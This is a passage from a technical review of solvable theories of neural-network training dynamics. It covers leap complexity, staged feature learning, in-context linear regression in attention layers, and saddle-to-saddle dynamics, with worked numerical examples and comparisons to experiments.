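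Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for a class of targets with Gaussian inputs. The proof covers two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with some other changes to gradient descent. The general statement also excludes some special choices of coefficients, and it applies only when every example is new. If training reuses examples, they conjecture that about d^1.5 examples could be enough for a leap of 3, which here means about 32,000 instead of a million.

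### Which feature comes next

Leap complexity gives the scale of the training time but not the exact timing or size of each drop in the loss. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure that predicts both for two-layer networks with small starting weights. It divides the hidden units into dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones. Training alternates between two phases.

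During a plateau, the active units have already reduced the loss as far as they can, and the remaining error is nearly constant. Each dormant unit turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with that error. Kunin and colleagues call this correlation the unit's utility. The unit's direction changes quickly while its size grows slowly, so the loss hardly moves. When the first dormant unit reaches a size of about 1, it becomes active. All the active units then adjust together, which makes the loss drop. This leaves a new error for the remaining dormant units, and the cycle repeats.

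In a two-layer linear network, the utility is highest along the strongest remaining mode, so the procedure again gives the strong-first order. Kunin and colleagues also study modular addition, where the network must compute the remainder when a + b is divided by p, as on a clock face. They represent each number by shifting a template vector of length p around a circle. Any template is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the strength of each wave is its Fourier coefficient. For a network whose units square their activation, they derive that groups of units learn one frequency at a time, from the largest coefficient to the smallest.

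They trained such a network with p = 20 and a template of three waves, with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. According to their formula, the loss should start at 6.56 and fall to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. The network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and the simulated procedure closely followed the real training run. The estimated lower bound on the waiting time is inversely proportional to the cube of the coefficient, so halving a coefficient multiplies the bound by eight if the dormant units are equally large.

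However, the order depends on how the numbers are encoded. Most earlier work on modular addition represents each number by a single 1 among zeros. All non-zero frequencies are equally strong in this encoding, so the order depends on the random start rather than the data. Kunin and colleagues also cite studies that found Fourier features in large language models doing arithmetic. These studies are evidence that similar features form in large models, but testing the predicted order would require measurements during training. The theory of Kunin and colleagues covers only two-layer networks, and they prove that the procedure matches gradient descent only for one simple kind of linear network.

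### Attention layers as students

The same approach works when both teacher and student are attention layers. Cui, Behrens and colleagues study a single softmax attention head in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (2024). The head's attention can be positional, depending on where the tokens are, or semantic, depending on what they contain. The teacher mixes the two in adjustable proportions. The theory becomes exact when the token dimension d and the number of training examples n go to infinity at a fixed ratio n/d.

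As n/d rises past a critical value, the solution with the lowest training loss switches abruptly from positional to semantic. The more positional the teacher, the more data the switch requires. Cui and colleagues also compared the attention layer with a simpler model that can only use position. The simpler model did better until there was enough data for semantic attention, and in some cases a little beyond that point.

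This result establishes which solution is best, but not whether training finds it. Cui and colleagues reached the positional solution by starting gradient descent at the positional encoding, and the semantic one by starting at the teacher's own weights, which are unavailable in practice. From random starts, training could end at either solution or get stuck elsewhere. So the theory does not show that a network switches from positional to semantic attention *during* training.

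Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, allow the teacher's attention matrix to have a rank proportional to d, so the number of examples has to grow as d². They calculate the test error and the distribution of singular values in the trained weights. Many singular values are exactly zero, and with enough data the rest split into two groups. When the strengths of the teacher's modes follow a power law, the student recovers the strong modes first as the training set grows. Deep linear networks learn modes in a similar order, but over training time rather than with more data.

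Boncoraglio and colleagues trained with Adam, a standard optimiser for transformers, and their results still matched the theory. This is partly to be expected, because the theory describes the minimum of the loss and so applies to any optimiser that reaches it. The researchers describe the similarity to the weights of realistic transformers as only qualitative.

### How large the tested networks were

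| Prediction | Network trained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Error over time (Goldt and colleagues) | 784 inputs, 4 teacher units | Close match in single runs |
| Loss drops set by leaps (Abbe and colleagues) | 100 inputs, 300 hidden units | Products learned in the predicted sequence |
| Order of frequencies (Kunin and colleagues) | 18 hidden units, p = 20 | Match in order and approximate timing |
| Positional or semantic solution (Cui and colleagues) | One head, 2 tokens, d = 1000 | Good match from chosen starting points |
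| Test error and singular values (Boncoraglio and colleagues) | One head, d = 100 for error and 200 for singular values | Close match |

These networks have at most tens of thousands of trained weights, and Kimi K3 has tens of millions of times as many. The tests show that formulas for infinite size can be accurate at d = 100, but they provide little evidence about extrapolation, because all of them used data from the same kind of artificial task that the theory assumes.

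### Unknown teachers and non-Gaussian data

The main objection to extrapolating from these models is that a language model has no known teacher and its inputs are not Gaussian.

Without a teacher, researchers can still compute the overlaps among a network's own units, but not R, which is what shows specialisation. The exception is distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs and the teacher's weights may be available. This case matters for subliminal learning. Leap complexity and Alternating Gradient Flows require only a description of the target, such as its products or Fourier coefficients. For modular addition, this description comes with the task. Nobody has an equivalent for next-token prediction, so researchers can use these theories to explain a language model's order of learning afterwards, but can seldom predict it.

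The derivation requires the activations to be Gaussian, but not the inputs, so the Gaussian assumption is less restrictive than it seems. A sum of many small contributions is often close to Gaussian even when the contributions themselves are not. This is the basis of Gaussian universality, the finding that a network trained on non-Gaussian data can behave as if it had learned from Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance.

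Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, extended the overlap equations to inputs with any covariance. They showed that, when the network has many inputs, the learning curve depends on the input distribution only through the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its independent directions. Small, widely spread eigenvalues make the plateau hard to see, which helps explain why plateaus are prominent in the classic theory but rarely stand out in practice. The average eigenvalue is about 15.9 for Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and only 0.112 for the MNIST digits. Yoshida and Okada suggest that training on MNIST may have a plateau that is too low and long to notice. A model with standard Gaussian inputs can therefore be misleading about plateaus even where one with Gaussian inputs matched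 to the data's covariance would not be.

Goldt and colleagues replaced the Gaussian inputs with MNIST images, still labelled by an artificial teacher, and found the same relation between final error and the number of surplus student units. The input distribution can therefore change the plateau without changing this relation, so universality has to be checked separately for each quantity. For attention, Boncoraglio and colleagues state that their results hold well beyond Gaussian data and cite several proofs, but their own tests used synthetic tokens. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (2025) also says that the Gaussian assumption can be relaxed.

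Universality can fail when a few inputs dominate an activation, because the weighted sum of inputs is then no longer close to Gaussian. For example, the target x₁² − 1 has a leap of 2 if x₁ is Gaussian. If x₁ is instead always +1 or −1, with the same mean and variance, the target is always zero and there is nothing to learn.

A more serious failure for language occurs when the covariance doesn't capture the structure to be learned. Suppose the data again contain two random signs, x₁ and x₂, but now also include their product, x₃. In these data x₁ and x₂ determine x₃, but in the matched Gaussian data the three numbers are independent, so nobody could predict one from the others. A language model also predicts one part of its data from the rest, so replacing the text with matched Gaussian data would change the target along with the inputs, whereas in the MNIST experiment the teacher stayed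 the same.

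## In-context linear regression: an exact theory of one attention layer

The student networks described so far learn one fixed rule and store it in their weights. In-context linear regression gives every prompt its own rule, so the weights have to store a method for working out the rule from examples. Theorists can write that method down exactly for a single linear attention layer.

### What the layer computes

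A prompt consists of ℓ pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xℓ, yℓ) and a query z. Each x is a vector of d numbers, and each y equals w·x, sometimes with added noise, where w is a hidden vector specific to the prompt. The layer predicts w·z, and training lowers its squared error over many prompts.

Each pair enters the layer as one token, and the query enters with a zero in place of its y. The layer scores example i as xᵢᵀUz, where the matrix U combines the key and query weights. It multiplies this score by v·yᵢ, where v is a value weight, and averages over the examples. The prediction is therefore

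ŷ = bᵀ(vU)z, where b = (1/ℓ) Σ yᵢxᵢ

The prompt affects the prediction only through b, the average of x times y. The formula leaves out a few other weights that theorists usually start at zero. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) show in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* that weights started at zero in this way stay there throughout training.

Gradient descent leads to the same formula. Suppose we fit an estimate ŵ to the prompt by gradient descent on (1/2ℓ) Σ (yᵢ − ŵ·xᵢ)². At ŵ = 0 the gradient is −b, so one step with learning rate η gives ŵ = ηb. A *preconditioned* step replaces η with a matrix P, which allows a different step size in each direction. Then ŵ = Pb and the prediction is bᵀPᵀz, which is the attention formula with Pᵀ = vU. For long prompts, b approaches Σxx w, where Σxx is the matrix of input correlations, so the best P is the inverse of Σxx.

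Take inputs with two uncorrelated components, of variance 4 and 1, and let the hidden rule be w = (1, 3).

| x | y | y times x |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | (10, 5) |
| (2, −1) | −1 | (−2, 1) |
| (−2, 1) | 1 | (−2, 1) |
| (−2, −1) | −5 | (10, 5) |

The average of the last column is b = (4, 3). For the query z = (1, 1), the right answer is 4. A plain gradient step with η = 1 gives ŵ = (4, 3) and predicts 7. Other learning rates only rescale (4, 3), so none recovers the rule. The preconditioned step divides the first component by 4, which gives ŵ = (1, 3) and the correct prediction.

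Without the last example, b becomes (2, 2.33), and the same P gives a prediction of 2.83. Ordinary least squares would still recover w exactly from the three remaining examples, but the attention layer cannot, because its weights fix P in advance while the correlations among the inputs vary from prompt to prompt.

Training partly compensates for this. Zhang and colleagues derived the P of a fully trained layer:

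P = (Σxx + (Σxx + T·I)/ℓ)⁻¹

Here T is the total variance of the inputs and I is the identity matrix. A layer trained on prompts of four examples predicts only 1.84 for the full prompt above, while a layer trained on prompts of 100 examples predicts 3.81 when it receives the same four examples 25 times each. In short prompts b is a noisy indicator of w, so the weights that minimize average error shrink every estimate towards zero.

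Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that gradient flow converges to a solution of this kind and that its error is close to the best achievable. They also found that the layer's estimates can be wrong when the input variances change after training. For example, if the first input component has variance 8 at test time instead of 4, its entry in b doubles on long prompts, but P still divides by 4, so the layer estimates the first coefficient as 2 when it is 1.

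### How much data and how many rules

A trained layer can do badly on new rules because it saw too few training prompts, too few distinct rules or too few examples per prompt. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) gives the layer's error for any combination of the three. The prediction is linear in P, so training is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) with about d² unknowns, and the error can be calculated with random matrix theory.

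Their formulas hold as d goes to infinity with three ratios fixed:

- ℓ/d, because estimating d coefficients takes on the order of d examples
- k/d, where k is the number of distinct rules in training, because the rules have to cover d directions
- n/d², where n is the number of training prompts, because the layer has about d² weights to set

For d = 100, these ratios correspond to roughly 100 examples per prompt, 100 distinct rules and 10,000 training prompts. Parts of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations at d = 100 agree closely with it.

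More training prompts do not always help. If prompts are long, rules are plentiful and the penalty is negligible, the error on new rules depends only on r = n/d² and the noise variance ρ. It is 1 − r + ρ/(1 − r) when r is below 1, and ρr/(r − 1) when r is above 1. With d = 100 and ρ = 0.01 this gives:

| Training prompts | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 10,100 | 11,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
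| Error on new rules | 0.52 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A layer that always outputs zero also has an error of 1.01. Statisticians call this pattern of fall, rise and second fall *double descent*. Near n = d², the layer has just enough weights to fit every training answer, including the noise, and the fit becomes extremely unstable. A larger penalty flattens the peak. Lu and colleagues consider double descent unlikely when every training example is new, which is nearly true for large language models.

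The number of distinct rules, k, determines whether the layer learns in context. Lu and colleagues measure this as the error on new rules minus the error on training rules. A large gap means the layer has specialised in the rules it trained on. With very long prompts, many training prompts and little noise, the gap is about 1 − k/d while k is less than d, and zero once k reaches d. At d = 100, for example, the gap is about 0.75 for 25 rules and 0.5 for 50. The abrupt change in slope at k = d is a phase transition.

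The reason is that fifty training rules span only 50 of the 100 directions, and the layer learns to recover w within that subspace. A new rule lies partly outside it, and the part outside makes up, on average, half of the rule's squared length. "Memorising" here therefore means tuning P to a subspace, which is less than storing the individual rules. A true memoriser would store all k rules and weight each by how well it fits the prompt. It would need a number of rules exponential in d to do well on new ones.

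Lu and colleagues then trained small nonlinear transformers on the same kind of data, using Adam. Double descent appeared in every architecture. In the theory, the peak occurs at a number of prompts proportional to d². The measured exponents of d were 1.66 for softmax attention alone, and 2.13 and 2.08 for two and three blocks of softmax attention with feed-forward layers. The gap between new and old rules also closed, but at a value of k somewhat below d. Both phenomena and the approximate scaling carried over to these networks, but the exact threshold did not. Lu and colleagues did not expect the layer's specific algorithm to carry over.

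That theory assumes that test rules come from the same distribution as the training rules. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* and derive the exact error for any mismatch between the covariances of training and test rules. They use this result to build a measure of alignment that also predicts the performance of nonlinear transformers. When the covariances can differ, more diverse training can help or harm. If the test rules vary along only a few directions, a layer that specialised in those directions can beat one trained on all directions. Whether to diversify the training tasks, as the phase transition seems to recommend, therefore depends on the test tasks.

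The theory also assumes that the examples in a prompt are independent, whereas neighbouring pieces of text are correlated. *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (2026) studies correlated examples, for which an effective context length replaces the number of examples.

### The order of learning

Unlike Lu and colleagues, who describe the layer at the end of training, Zhang and colleagues follow it from the start. They first treat U as a single trainable matrix, as most theoretical work does. The layer is then equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are products of the entries of b and z. Since the output is a single number, the network has only one mode to learn. If the weights start small, the loss stays on one plateau and then drops once.

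Actual transformers train the key and query matrices separately. In the simplest version, each head has one key vector, one query vector and one value weight, and its contribution to the output is the product of all three. Training from small weights then proceeds head by head. One head's key and query turn towards the input direction with the largest variance and grow, then another head takes the next direction, and so on. While a head is learning a direction with variance c, its value weight u approximately follows

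τ du/dt = c²u² − c³(1 + (1 + T/c)/ℓ)u⁵

Near zero, the growth is proportional to u² because three small factors are multiplied together. For heads that start at the same size, the waiting time is therefore proportional to 1/c².

Zhang and colleagues tested this on prompts of 31 examples with four input directions, whose variances were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their formula gives the loss at each stage:

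| Directions learned | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The plateaus in six training runs matched these values well. By the 1/c² rule, the weakest direction takes 16 times as long as the strongest.

At each plateau the layer performs principal component regression. After two drops in the loss, it fits the prompt along the two directions of highest variance and ignores the query's other components. If training stopped early, the layer would therefore do well on rules that depend on high-variance directions and badly on others, however many examples the prompt contains.

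Merging the key and query matrices makes the loss fall in a single drop instead of several drops separated by plateaus, although both versions converge to the same solution in this setting. A theorist who uses the merged form could therefore wrongly predict that in-context learning arrives all at once. Zhang and colleagues found the same difference when they added the softmax. Giving each head more than one key–query pair removes or shortens some of the plateaus, because a value weight that has already grown speeds up the learning of the other pairs in its head. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) derives closed-form training curves for a related model, in which the variances of the inputs again set the learning times.

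### In-context learning that fades

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, every prompt has a new rule, so memorising rules would not lower the loss. When rules recur, a network can acquire in-context learning and later lose it.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on prompts of 16 noisy examples with d = 8, varying the number of distinct rules from 1 to 32,768. They compared each network with two ideal predictors: ridge regression, which works for any rule, and the true memoriser described above. Networks trained on up to 128 rules ended up close to the memoriser, while those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. With between 16 and 128 rules, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their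 error on new rules fell and later rose.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In Bayesian statistics, the preference between two solutions after n examples depends on how n × (difference in loss) compares with log n × (difference in complexity). Complexity here is the *local learning coefficient*, roughly the number of parameters a solution effectively uses. Suppose the memorising solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a complexity higher by 20. The simpler solution is preferred until n reaches about 20,000, and the more accurate one after that. Halving the difference in loss moves the switch to about 43,000. More rules bring the two solutions closer in loss and make memorising more complex, so the switch should come later.

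The complexity measurements partly support this account. The estimated complexity of the memorising networks rose with the number of rules and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the fading began. But it stopped rising above 32 rules, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. The Bayesian argument also implies that memorisation should always replace ridge regression eventually, yet networks trained on many rules kept using ridge regression throughout training. They leave the reason open. They also stress that gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so the formula is an analogy for training.

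These results limit how far the linear theory's threshold carries over. For d = 8, the theory predicts a transition at about eight rules, but Carroll and colleagues' transformers still specialised at 128. Their setup differs from Lu and colleagues' in dimension, noise and training procedure, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. One plausible explanation is that the linear layer's prediction is always linear in b, so it cannot act as a true memoriser, whereas a deeper network can come close.

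In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined a network's internals as its in-context learning faded. Their two-layer, attention-only transformer received two labelled handwritten characters and had to label a third from the same class as one of them. Because each class kept its label throughout training, the network could get the label either from the prompt or from its weights.

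To test whether the network used the prompt or its memory of training, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training it followed the prompt, and later it gave the label it had learned. Even then, it needed that label to appear somewhere in the prompt, and it used its memory to pick the label out.

The two strategies use some of the same components. In the early strategy, a first-layer head copies information from each character to the label that follows it, and a second-layer head, called an *induction head*, uses this information to find the label that follows a matching character. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, behaviour hardly changed for checkpoints after the initial phase. The switch between strategies therefore happened in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended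 to their own position instead.

In this account, in-context learning appears because the slower strategy helps build the second layer that both strategies need, and it fades because the two compete over the first layer. Singh and colleagues wrote a minimal mathematical model of this cooperation and competition. The model led them to change the data by making the matching character in the prompt identical to the query, and in-context learning then persisted. An intervention suggested by the model therefore transferred to the network, although the network was tiny and the researchers built the model after studying it.

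### Putting the softmax back

Boursier and Boyer (2026) explain why leaving out the softmax can be harmless in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*. Softmax weights each token x by the exponential of its score, a·x, where the vector a is a linear function of the query. With infinitely many tokens drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Γ, the weighted average is Γa, so softmax attention is exactly linear in the query. This result depends on the Gaussian distribution. If each token is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the weighted average is tanh(a), which is close to a when a is small but never exceeds 1.

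Boursier and Boyer prove that the outputs and gradients of softmax attention approach their infinite-prompt values as prompts lengthen. A softmax layer trained on in-context regression therefore gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error if the training prompts are long enough. The theorem gives no convergence rate. It also holds d fixed while the prompt grows, whereas Lu and colleagues let both grow together, so it does not automatically extend their formulas to softmax. In experiments with d = 5, linear attention had consistently lower error than softmax, and the difference shrank as prompts lengthened.

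Softmax does better on other tasks. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) gave one-layer transformers labeled points on a sphere, with classes and boundaries that changed from prompt to prompt. They show that linear attention can again carry out one gradient step from zero, this time on the cross-entropy loss. Softmax attention can carry out a gradient step in a richer feature space, where each example's influence falls off smoothly with its distance from the query. Its step size is also smaller when many examples lie near the query. Trained layers of both kinds used these solutions, and softmax did better on the harder versions of the task. The linear theory is a good guide to softmax when the hidden rule is linear and prompts are long, but it doesn't capture softmax's ability to use local information.

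Classification with cross-entropy is closer to the training of language models than regression is. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attention linear but passes the output through a softmax to get the probability of one of two classes. In the paper's high-dimensional limit, the layer's raw output is a rescaled copy of the correct value, plus noise from the limited number of examples in the prompt and noise from the limited number of training prompts. More training prompts reduce the noise but do not necessarily improve calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The layer can shift between underconfidence and overconfidence as data increase.

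This prediction closely matched linear attention layers with all their weights trained. A standard softmax layer behaved only roughly the same way, and its outputs varied less than the theory predicts for linear attention. Longer prompts brought its outputs closer to the correct values, but more training prompts did not do so consistently. In this setting, the theory holds up under the choice of loss, but its numbers are wrong when the attention uses softmax.

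### Do language models learn in context this way?

All the networks in these experiments were trained from scratch on the same kind of prompt used to test them. A language model acquires in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text, so it may use a different method. Lu and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on which algorithm full transformers use, even when the transformers are trained on linear regression.

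In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2023), Dai and colleagues made an early case that in-context learning works like gradient descent. They compared GPT-style models given examples in the prompt with the same models fine-tuned on those examples, and found that the two procedures changed the models' behaviour in similar ways.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi disputed this conclusion in *Do pretrained Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent?*. They objected that earlier demonstrations used either networks trained explicitly for in-context learning or hand-built weights unlike those of real models. In their tests on LLaMA-7B, which has about 400 times fewer parameters than Kimi K3, in-context learning and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. The one-layer theory cannot reproduce any effect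 of order, because b is an average and does not depend on the order of the examples.

Deutch and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2024), found that untrained models, which cannot learn in context, scored about as high as trained ones on the usual measures of similarity between in-context learning and gradient descent. They also noted that a gradient update to an early layer depends on the later layers, whereas a model reading a prompt passes information only from earlier layers to later ones. A version of gradient descent that respects this restriction resembled in-context learning more closely. These results weaken the original evidence but do not rule out every form of the hypothesis.

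Another account is that the model uses induction heads, which find an earlier match and copy what followed it. The two accounts are more similar than they seem. In Dragutinović and colleagues' softmax layer, an example's influence falls with its distance from the query, at a rate learned in training. If it falls very steeply, the layer copies the label of the nearest example. Showing that a model's output resembles a gradient step is therefore weak evidence about its mechanism.

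The weakness that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett identified suggests a more specific test. If a model takes one gradient step with a fixed preconditioner, doubling the variance of one input should make it overestimate that input's coefficient twofold on long prompts. A model that fits the examples properly would not make this error. Several gradient steps in successive layers could also avoid it, so the test can rule out a single fixed step but not gradient descent in general.

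## Adding softmax, many heads and depth

Each of the exact solutions so far leaves out either depth or nonlinearity. A transformer has both, with many softmax heads in every layer. The saddle-to-saddle theory of Zhang, Saxe and Latham is the most general link between the solvable models and such a network. It treats hidden neurons, convolutional kernels and attention heads as the same kind of unit. The first two of its three steps hold for almost any layer, including softmax attention, but the third, which describes training, relies on calculations for much simpler networks.

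### Smaller networks inside larger ones

Zhang and colleagues write the network in terms of one of its layers:

f(x) = g_out( Σᵢ φ(g_in(x); uᵢ)·vᵢ )

Here g_in stands for everything before the layer and g_out for everything after it. Each unit i has incoming weights uᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ. For an attention head, uᵢ contains the key and query weights, φ is the weighted average of the tokens, and vᵢ contains the value weights.

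The first step concerns fixed points, where the gradient is zero and training stops. Suppose a network with a single unit in one layer is at a fixed point, and the unit's outgoing weight is 3. If we replace that unit with two that have the same incoming weights as the original and outgoing weights of 1 and 2, the output is unchanged. The gradient for each outgoing weight is the same as before, and the gradients for the incoming weights are one third and two thirds of the old one, so all of them are zero. The larger network is also at a fixed point, even though it could fit the data better. Under mild conditions this point is a saddle, so training can slow down there but eventually escapes. The argument works in any layer of a deep network, because it requires only that the units are interchangeable and their contributions are summed.

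Many architectures allow other ways to embed a small network in a large one, such as adding a unit whose weights are all zero. This doesn't work for softmax attention, because a softmax head outputs an average of the tokens whatever its key and query weights are. The theorem guarantees only the exact-copy construction for softmax heads, but in the networks whose training Zhang and colleagues analysed, training visited only saddles of the other kinds.

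The second step is to show that paths connect these saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A unit with zero weights stays at zero if its output is also zero, and two ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional. Each such relation confines the weights to an *invariant manifold*, a surface that gradient flow never leaves, and makes the network behave as if it had one fewer unit. If a small push breaks exactly one relation, the network moves along a manifold with one more effective unit until it reaches a fixed point there. This holds for any training data and any smooth loss.

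But a randomly initialised network doesn't start on one of these surfaces, and nothing in the first two steps makes training break the relations one at a time.

### Two reasons for learning in stages

The third step explains why training can nevertheless stay close to these paths. Zhang and colleagues derive it for squared loss, small random starting weights and two layers of weights. A single attention layer counts as two because its value weights come after its key and query weights. The cause depends on how φ varies with the incoming weights.

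If φ is linear in its weights, the separation of timescales comes from the data. As in deep linear networks, all the hidden units grow fastest along the strongest mode, so their weights form a nearly rank-one matrix and the units act as one.

In linear attention, φ is quadratic, because the key and query weights multiply each other. The starting weights then separate the timescales. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², with solution

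v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t)

Suppose three heads start at 0.010, 0.009 and 0.005. When the first reaches 1, at t = 99, the second has reached only 0.083 and the third 0.0099. Under exponential growth they would have reached 0.9 and 0.5. Small initial differences therefore grow until one head has learned while the others are still near zero. This explains why the heads in linear attention learn one at a time even when all the input directions have equal variance.

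The two causes imply different responses to changes in training, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding hidden units to a linear network hardly affected its loss curve, whereas adding heads to linear attention shortened the plateaus, because the largest starting values are closer together when there are more heads. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau but the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in linear attention.

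Separation by the data produces low-rank weights, and separation by initialisation produces sparse ones, according to the conference abstract of Zhang and colleagues. In principle, researchers could identify the cause in a transformer by checking whether many heads share one pattern during a plateau or only a few heads are active.

Learning in stages does not strictly require small starting weights. A linear network that started from large, low-rank weights also learned in stages, although its loss fell immediately at first and the plateaus came later. Staged learning depends on starting close to a manifold with too few effective units for the task.

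Zhang and colleagues also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart. In the linear theory, a single strength determines how long the second plateau lasts. This strength is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 and 1.38 for 3 and 5, and the plateau was longer for 3 and 5, as the theory predicts. Each drop in the loss coincided with the growth of one singular value in the first-layer weights. These results are evidence for the mechanism on real images, though in small networks.

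The theory covers different kinds of layer to different degrees:

| Layer | Ways to contain a smaller network | Cause of separated timescales | Basis for the account of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Copies, zero units, proportional units, linear combinations | Data | Derived for two layers |
| ReLU | Copies, zero units, proportional units | Data | Conjecture and simulations |
| Linear attention | Copies, zero units | Starting weights | Derived for one attention layer |
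| Tanh | Copies, zero units | Data, before the first drop only | No prediction after the first drop |
| Softmax attention | Copies | Not derived | Simulation only |

Even the derivations marked in the table are partly heuristic. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have proved the whole saddle-to-saddle trajectory only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights.

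Tanh networks show how the account can fail. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the hidden units first line up along one direction, as in a linear network. But if two tanh units have proportional weights, those weights don't stay proportional as they grow, so nothing guides the network to the next saddle. GELU and SiLU, two smooth activation functions common in transformers, are also nearly linear at zero and curved further out, so the account probably fails for them in the same way.

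When the attention scores sᵢ are small, softmax gives token i a weight of about (1 + sᵢ − s̄)/n, where n is the number of tokens and s̄ is the mean score. The first term averages all the tokens equally. In in-context linear regression, this average is uncorrelated with the answer because the inputs and the hidden rules are independent and average to zero. Early learning is therefore driven by the sᵢ − s̄ part, which amounts to linear attention with the mean score subtracted. That may be why Zhang, Singh and colleagues saw similar stages with and without softmax. In ordinary text, words that have already occurred tend to recur, so the equal average helps predict the next token. Softmax heads trained on text may therefore start learning differently from linear ones.

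### Leaving the first saddle in a deep network

For deep networks, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the way φ depends on a unit's own weights still determines which cause separates the timescales. Their simulations of three-layer networks, and of a linear attention layer followed by two linear layers, showed the expected stages. Two other papers analyse training in deep nonlinear networks mathematically, but only up to the escape from the first saddle, where the weights that slow training are close to zero.

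*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) examines what structure the weights have as training leaves this saddle. In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^L. Bantzis and colleagues use this property to separate the direction of the weights from their size. If the weights start small enough, their direction settles while the network is still near the saddle, and their size then grows faster and faster along that "escape direction".

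Along the fastest escape direction, deeper layers are provably closer to rank one. In layer ℓ, the singular values other than the largest contribute at most a share of order 1/√ℓ to the sum of squared singular values. But the constants are large. The bound depends on a ratio a, which is the size of the inputs times the size of the initial gradient, divided by the escape speed. If a is 2, the bound is below 100 per cent only from layer 450 onwards, so it would not constrain any layer of a network as deep as Kimi K3, which has 93 layers.

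Their experiment suggests that the effect appears much earlier than the bound requires. In a six-layer network trained on MNIST, each layer had one dominant singular value after the first escape, most clearly in layers four to six. A second appeared after another plateau. The plateaus were less distinct with four layers, so Bantzis and colleagues suggest that ReLU networks may need depth as well as small starting weights to learn in clear stages.

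A deep linear network leaves the first saddle with every layer close to rank one, but the early layers of a ReLU network can behave differently. Bantzis and colleagues give a counterexample with eight points around a circle, labelled alternately +1 and −1. For a three-layer ReLU network, the fastest escape with rank-one layers has speed 0.414, but an escape with a rank-two first layer has speed 0.5. Wider networks were more likely to take the faster escape. For later saddles, Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that the *bottleneck rank* rises from one plateau to the next. This is the smallest number of dimensions through which the function can pass all its information at some intermediate point.

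A second analysis of training, *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026), examines how long the first plateau lasts. It covers fully connected networks with a single output and smooth activation functions, including tanh, GELU and SiLU. It starts from the conservation law that makes deep linear networks solvable, under which the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers stays constant. With a nonlinear activation σ, this difference drifts at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is a unit's input. For tanh, this expression is about −0.0007 at z = 0.1 and −0.34 at z = 1, so the linear law is nearly exact close to the saddle and fails once inputs are well into the curved part of the activation function.

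Using this approximate law, Rawal and DeWeese prove that the length of the plateau depends on how many layers start small, not on the total number of layers. If the first r layers start at size ε and the rest at ordinary size, the escape time is constant for r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r−2) for larger r. The simplified equation that they use to introduce the result gives these times for the small layers to grow to 0.1, with all other constants set to 1:

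| Layers that start small | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

The escape time is also inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the vector of correlations between the output and the inputs, which researchers can compute from the dataset before training. Rawal and DeWeese tested both predictions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each value of r, they set one constant from a single MNIST condition. The formula then closely matched the other escape times, including those on CIFAR-10, under both ordinary and stochastic gradient descent. The theory's quantitative predictions therefore hold for small nonlinear networks trained on real images. The theory does not cover targets with Γ = 0, such as the product of two random signs.

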